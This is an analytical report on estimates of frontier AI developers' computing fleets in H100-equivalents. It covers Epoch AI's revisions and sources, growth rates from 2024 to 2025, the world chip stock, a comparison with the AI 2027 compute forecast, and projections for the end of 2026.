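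Google's TPUs are a similar case. In 2024, The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* reported Epoch's estimate of at least 600,000 H100e. Epoch now estimates 916,000 H100e for the end of 2024, about 50% more, but the two numbers measure different things. The earlier one was based on a SemiAnalysis report that Google had "millions" of TPUs in data centres drawing over 1 gigawatt in September 2024. Epoch converted this to about 650,000 H100e by assuming that the whole fleet was as efficient as the TPUv4.

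The 916,000, by contrast, covers every TPU Google had bought by the end of December. Epoch now estimates that 71% of Google's chips were running at that date, or about 650,000 of the 916,000. This matches the first estimate partly by luck, since Google must have installed more TPUs between September and December. But the comparison gives no reason to think that the first estimate was far too low.

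The changes below are real revisions.

| When | Quantity | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Computing power of Google's TPUs | +36% | Experts said Google moved to new generations faster than Epoch had assumed |
| March 2026 | Number of Trainium2 chips | 2.5 million to 1.4 million (−44%) | Amazon published a number |
| April 2026 | World total | About −5% | Oracle's chips counted twice |
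| May to September 2026 | DeepMind's fleet | Just under 2 million to 1.58 million H100e | Mainly a lower estimate of the share of Google's chips in operation |
| September 2026 | SpaceXAI's fleet | 615,000 to 635,000 H100e (+3%) | None given |

Epoch AI logged and clearly explained the first two changes. The change for DeepMind is harder to trace because the explorer's changelog, which starts in September, doesn't cover it. In May, Epoch assumed that about 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running and guessed that DeepMind used slightly under half. The September model has 3.42 million running, and DeepMind's share is 46%. Epoch had warned in May that its estimates were more tentative than its usual data.

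The two largest revisions are bigger than Epoch's current intervals would suggest. Its interval for Google's TPUs at the end of 2025 runs from 18% below the median to 22% above it, so another upward revision of 36% would put the new median well outside that range. Because TPUs are three-quarters of Google's fleet, the same revision would raise DeepMind's median only to about 2 million H100e, which is still within its current interval.

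Both revisions concern chips that hyperscalers design for their own data centres. These chips have no public price and often no published sales figure. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch can adjust its assumptions to match totals the company has published.

The estimate for OpenAI has also been stable, at about 1.7 million H100e in both May and September. That isn't strong evidence that it is right, because both versions start from the same figure of 1.9 gigawatts. The estimate for Anthropic is the most likely to change next. Epoch made it before Anthropic published its prospectus, and the compute costs in the prospectus suggest a fleet somewhat below the current median.

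### How many independent sources there are

Dozens of articles report these numbers, but many of them use Epoch's data, so their agreement with Epoch doesn't confirm its estimates. Epoch is the source for The Decoder's figures for Google's TPUs and the world total, Network World's hyperscaler share, Voronoi's chart of chip sales and the Federal Reserve's comparison of countries.

The gigawatt figures for OpenAI and Anthropic have an even narrower base, a single OpenAI memo. Quartz (2026), relaying reports by Bloomberg and CNBC, and *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by Kim, all describe that memo and give 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI and 1.4 for Anthropic. In the memo, OpenAI also predicted that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026, while the outside forecasters cited by Epoch expected 5 to 6. OpenAI may simply have been more cautious,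 but the lower forecast suited its argument to investors.

SemiAnalysis is the most obvious alternative to Epoch, since it has its own models of chips and data centres. Its founder, Dylan Patel, said that OpenAI started 2026 with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with "less than 2". The first number fits OpenAI's figures, but the second would fit almost any estimate for Anthropic.

Where SemiAnalysis has published more specific numbers, they differ materially from Epoch's. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind had about 1.37 million H100e for training. Adding the 600,000 that Epoch assigns to Gemini's business customers brings the total to almost 2 million, excluding the chips that serve consumers. That total would have put DeepMind ahead of OpenAI. For Meta, SemiAnalysis's split of the chips added in 2025 implies about 730,000 to 920,000 H100e for the AI lab, compared with Epoch's 996,000.

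All four numbers are inside Epoch's intervals, but SemiAnalysis is only partly an independent check, because Epoch used SemiAnalysis's estimates of both splits when choosing those intervals. Epoch also takes rental prices, hyperscaler discounts and part of its Huawei count from SemiAnalysis. Epoch says that it relies heavily on analysts' public research and that its work doesn't replace the research they keep private. Some inputs have only one source. For example, Epoch's split of AMD's chips among buyers starts from Omdia's estimates for 2024, and Epoch isn't sure how reliable those are.

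An estimate from late 2024 is closer to a separate check. In *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, Charles put Google at 1 to 1.5 million H100e at the end of that year, based largely on Alphabet's capital spending. Epoch later estimated 1.36 million from Broadcom's revenue and Google's share of Nvidia's sales. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Charles assumed that a dollar spent on TPUs buys no more computing power than one spent on Nvidia's GPUs. At Epoch's prices, it buys about three times as much peak arithmetic. His figure for Meta, 600,000 H100e, was Meta's forecast. Charles found Epoch's 2024 estimates only after writing his own and thought the two weren't independent, since they probably used much of the same evidence.

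The world total can be compared with AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which modelled supply-chain bottlenecks in chip production. It projected tenfold growth from March 2025 to 100 million H100e in December 2027, which implies about 10 million at the start. Epoch's total tripled during 2025 to 20 million, so it would have been about 8.8 million at the end of March if growth was steady. A difference of 14% is small for estimates of this kind. But a sound world total is little help in estimating how Google or Meta divides its chips, and no public estimate of either split is independent of the few remarks and analyst figures that Epoch already uses.

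## How quickly the fleets are growing

The five large US developers together had about four times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as a year earlier. The table compares Epoch AI's median estimates for the two dates.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 H100e | 1.74 million H100e | 4.5× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 5.7× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 3.8× |
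| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 3.1× |
| Sum of the medians | 1.5 million | 6.1 million | 4.2× |

The 386,000 for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's launch announcement. Its documentation has 384,000.

The sums are approximate because adding medians doesn't give the exact median of the total when the distributions are skewed. If the five estimates are independent, the median total is about 3% higher than the sum for 2024 and 2% higher for 2025, which hardly changes the growth rate.

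Errors in the estimates themselves matter more. On the same assumption, a 90% interval for the growth of the total is about 3 to 5.6 times. That is probably too wide, since some errors affect both years equally. For instance, if OpenAI's gigawatts were facility power, its fleet would be smaller in both years, but its growth would be about the same.

The growth rates of individual developers are less certain. Anthropic's 5.7-fold growth comes from comparing an estimate based on spending with one based on power, and its cloud bills alone suggest 3.4-fold to 4.2-fold. For the labs inside Google and Meta, most of the estimated growth comes from the parent company's running fleet, which grew 3.6-fold at Google and 3.1-fold at Meta. The rest comes from Epoch's assumptions about the labs' shares, plus Meta's rented chips. SpaceXAI grew most slowly, and its rate is the best supported.

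### Growth in power and growth per watt

A fleet can grow because it uses more electricity or because its chips do more arithmetic per watt. OpenAI's power figures make it possible to separate the two.

| OpenAI | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | 3.0× | 3.2× |
| H100e per MW | 515 | 643 | 917 | 1.25× | 1.43× |
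| Fleet | 103,000 H100e | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 3.7× | 4.5× |

Each year's third growth rate is the product of the first two. On a logarithmic scale, extra power accounts for more than 80% of the growth in 2024 and about three-quarters in 2025.

Because OpenAI rounded its figures, its electrical power could have grown by a factor of 2.2 to 4.3 in 2024 and 2.8 to 3.5 in 2025. Epoch inferred the gain in compute per watt, rather than measuring it, by assuming that OpenAI received the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling.

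Other data give a similar gain, though. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest data centre by computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when a Google site in Papillion held it with 80,000 H100e. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The two records therefore grow 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year, so computing power per watt at the largest sites has risen about 1.4-fold a year.

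In Epoch AI's January 2026 data, the chips sold worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 had 2.9 times the computing power and twice the design power of those sold a year earlier, so computing power per watt again grew by a factor of about 1.4. All three comparisons mostly reflect one event, the switch from Hopper to Blackwell, so they are poor evidence that the gain will recur every year.

OpenAI has already gained much of the extra computing power per megawatt that switching to GB200s can provide. A fleet of only GB200s would provide about 1,200 H100e per megawatt, just 30% more than OpenAI's average at the end of 2025. Getting much more per megawatt requires Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not booked any Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter. Most of the fleet's growth in 2026 therefore has to come from new power capacity.

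### The world's stock and its yearly additions

Epoch AI has published two global growth rates that look inconsistent. It estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval: 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. But it also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

Epoch got both figures by fitting a trend to quarterly sales, although people usually quote the 3.3 as the growth of the total stock. The figures differ partly because the 3.3 covers a longer period that includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and the H100. The 2.5 covers only the years since, when sales grew more slowly.

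The stock of chips can also grow faster than purchases, even over the same period. Suppose someone owns one chip, buys three this year, and then buys 2.5 times as many each year as the year before. The stock grows from 1 to 4, then to 11.5, then to about 30, which is 4-fold, 2.9-fold and 2.6-fold growth. The growth rate starts high because the initial stock is small relative to purchases, and then falls towards 2.5-fold a year.

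The world's stock of chips has grown in much the same way. The first three rows below are sums of Epoch's sales estimates, and the last two are projections based on quarterly sales continuing to grow 2.5-fold a year.

| Year | Added | Stock at year-end | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 million H100e | 1.6 million H100e | n/a |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | 6.9 million | 4.4× |
| 2025 | 13 million | 20 million | 2.9× |
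| 2026 (projection) | 33 million | 53 million | 2.6× |
| 2027 (projection) | 82 million | 135 million | 2.5× |

The 4.4-fold growth figure for 2024 is too high because Epoch's data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start that year. Counting only Nvidia and Google, which the data also cover for 2023, gives 3.6. The slowdown is still clear. Extending the 3.3-fold trend from the end of 2025 gives 66 million H100e for the end of 2026 instead of 53 million.

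Growth of 2.5-fold a year is close to the historical rate, and the surge of 2023 was an exception. Epoch AI's older, Nvidia-only series shows the total computing power of the company's chips growing about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

Spending suggests slightly lower growth in 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the hyperscalers' capital spending was growing about 70% a year and that computing power per dollar was improving about 30% a year. At those rates, additions in 2026 would be about 2.2 times (1.7 × 1.3) those in 2025, bringing the stock to about 49 million H100e at the end of the year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' expected AI spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, but some of that pays for leases and power contracts that won't provide computing capacity until later.

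Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Rubin. Money could also limit growth. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the five hyperscalers' combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow, but growth of 70% a year would soon require a lot of debt.

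### Inference capacity is growing faster

Measuring fleets in H100e understates how quickly the capacity to serve users is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The average H100e therefore came to provide about 1.8 times as much capacity to run agents.

An individual fleet can change much more than that. GB300s in large linked groups do about ten times as much agent work per H100e as H100s do. If a developer with 1 million H100s adds 1 million H100e of these GB300s, its fleet doubles in H100e, but its capacity for agents grows about 11-fold. The world's gain was much smaller because the world's stock already included many Blackwells a year earlier.

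Even this growth has probably not kept up with demand. According to a June summary by Bogaart and colleagues, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. That helps explain why developers have paid such high prices for immediately available capacity.

### The frontier developers' share

Calculating the five developers' share of the world's computing power requires comparing their fleets with the chips that are running, not with all chips sold. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 5 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2024 and 16 million a year later.

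| Developer | Share at the end of 2024 | Share at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8% | 11% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 8% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 5% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 4% | 4% |
| All five | 29% | 38% |

Epoch AI likewise concluded in May that the five developers probably had less than half of the world total. A longer lag would raise their share, but not above half. With a two-quarter lag, only about 12 million H100e would have been running at the end of 2025. The estimates for OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta's lab would also fall, leaving the five with about 5.4 million, or 45% of the total.

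The five developers' share of the world's running stock very probably rose in 2025. The world's stock grew 3.2-fold, and the rough interval above implies about a 90% chance that the developers' total grew faster. The older chips missing from Epoch's data make a rise more likely still, because including them would lower the 2024 share more than the 2025 share. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the rise, as their combined share grew from 12% to 18%.

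That kind of growth can't last long. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their fleets every year while the world's stock triples. After five years, they have about 80%. If the world's stock grew only 2.6-fold a year, they would reach that share in a little over three years.

From then on, their fleets could grow only about as fast as the world's chip production. Epoch calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require AI capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

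### From announcement to running chips

Announced gigawatts are a poor measure of how fast fleets are growing, because a data centre can take years to start operating after it is announced. Most projects go through five stages.

| Stage | What exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A plan | Anthropic's plan to invest $50 billion in US infrastructure, November 2025 |
| Contracted | A binding agreement, often with conditions | OpenAI's lease of about 8 GW in Ohio, August 2026; first capacity due in 2028, the rest by 2032 |
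| Powered | A building with electricity and cooling | Colossus 2 in October 2025, when its turbines appeared to be connected |
| Installed | Chips in racks | The 1.0 GW of GPUs that SpaceX reported for 31 March 2026 |
| Running | Chips that a developer can use | The 200 MW that Oracle reported at Abilene in April 2026 |

Epoch AI's world total falls between the stages, since it aims to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install.

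Anthropic's $50 billion plan shows how long the early stages take. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes what followed the announcement. Before construction began, five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1,428 megawatts of IT power. The financing company that leases TPUs to Anthropic arranged $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than 1 gigawatt of the chips. The first racks were being deployed by August 2026.

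The lenders are releasing the TPU money in about 16 instalments as the racks arrive. They expect to have paid out about $24 billion, or 70% of the total, by summer 2027, some 20 months after the announcement. If the racks arrive in proportion to the payments, roughly 0.7 gigawatts of TPUs will have arrived by then.

The planned 1,428 megawatts is about equal to Anthropic's total estimated capacity at the end of 2025, so adding it to the fleet when Anthropic announced the plan would have roughly doubled the count far too early.

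According to Epoch, lenders provided nearly $50 billion for this project, most of it with support from Broadcom or Google, even though Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced the plan. Construction and power took longer to arrange than the money. A developer's current compute bill is therefore a better guide to the chips it has running than its contracts are, although the bill has to be converted to chips at the right price.

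### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027, published in spring 2025, forecast 100 million H100e by December 2027, assuming that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year. So far, the forecast has been slightly too low.

| End of | AI 2027 | Epoch's count, or projection at 2.5× |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.9 million H100e |
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 53 million (projection) |
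| 2027 | 100 million | 135 million (projection) |

The units are more similar than they seem. AI 2027 rates chips by total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers exactly twice as fast as 16-bit numbers gets the same rating in both units.

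The forecast also leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance, such as the H20, the TPU v5e and Amazon's first Trainium. In Epoch's data, these chips add up to about 0.9 million H100e, less than 5% of the total at the end of 2025. Epoch's count would still be above the forecast without them.

Epoch's count for 2024 is lower, probably because it omits older chips. AI 2027 underestimated production in 2025, expecting the world to make 11 million H100e, 2.2 times as many as in 2024, but Epoch's figures imply about 13 million.

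If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will pass 100 million H100e around September 2027, a few months ahead of the forecast. Under the same projection, sales reach about 11 million H100e in the last quarter of 2026. If sales then stayed at that level, the stock would still reach 98 million by the end of 2027.

The forecasts for some individual companies were less accurate. AI 2027 projected that xAI would add 1.3 million H100e in 2025 and Google 2.2 million. Epoch estimates that xAI added about 0.4 million and Google 3.6 million. The forecast for OpenAI, which AI 2027 used as its example of the leading company, was closer. It started from 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and projected 3.4-fold annual growth, which gives 1.56 million at the end of 2025. Epoch's median estimate is 1.74 million.

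### Where the fleets stand at the end of 2026

In May, Epoch AI expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their computing power again in 2026. Evidence since then suggests that OpenAI may come close and that Anthropic will probably fall short.

Estimates based on OpenAI's planned spending and the power forecasts put its fleet at 4.3 to 6.7 million H100e by the end of December, 2.5 to 3.8 times its size a year earlier.

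Anthropic's spending has grown faster than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at 4-fold a year for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI, with Anthropic's spending rising from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But much of the recent increase went to expensive short-term capacity, so the number of chips has grown less than spending.

A rough estimate of Anthropic's fleet in December is 2.1 to 2.8 million H100e. Its payments to SpaceX of about $3.1 billion a month would be enough to rent around 0.94 million H100e at the price Google pays. Its longer-term commitments of $5.2 billion for the quarter would be enough to rent another 1.2 million at $2.00 an hour each, or 1.8 million at $1.30.

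Together those payments come to about $58 billion a year. If Anthropic's spending instead stays on its fourfold trend, it will reach about $66 billion a year by the end of December. Spending the extra $8 billion at the same long-term prices would bring the fleet to at most 3.5 million H100-equivalents.

The table combines the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic with weaker ones for the other three developers. None of these ranges is a 90% interval.

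| Developer | End of 2026 | Growth in 2026 | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.3 to 6.7 million H100e | 2.5 to 3.8× | Spending and construction go to plan |
| Anthropic | 2.1 to 3.5 million | 1.8 to 2.9× | SpaceX delivers on time |
| Google DeepMind | About 3.1 million | 2× | Google's running fleet doubles and DeepMind's share stays at 46% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.5 to 3.2 million | 2.5 to 3.2× | Meta keeps its share of the world's chips and the lab keeps 52% of Meta's |
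| SpaceXAI | 0.1 to 0.6 million | 0.2 to 0.9× | Leases start before new buildings open |

The five developers would have about 12 to 17 million H100e in total, 2 to 2.8 times as much as a year earlier. If the world is running about 42 million H100e by then, their share would be between 29% and 41%, compared with 38% at the end of 2025. Growth has therefore probably slowed from its fourfold pace in 2025, and there is no good evidence that their combined share is still rising. These conclusions could be wrong if Google or Meta has given its AI lab a much larger share of its chips this year, because the estimates assume that both labs' shares are the same as last year.
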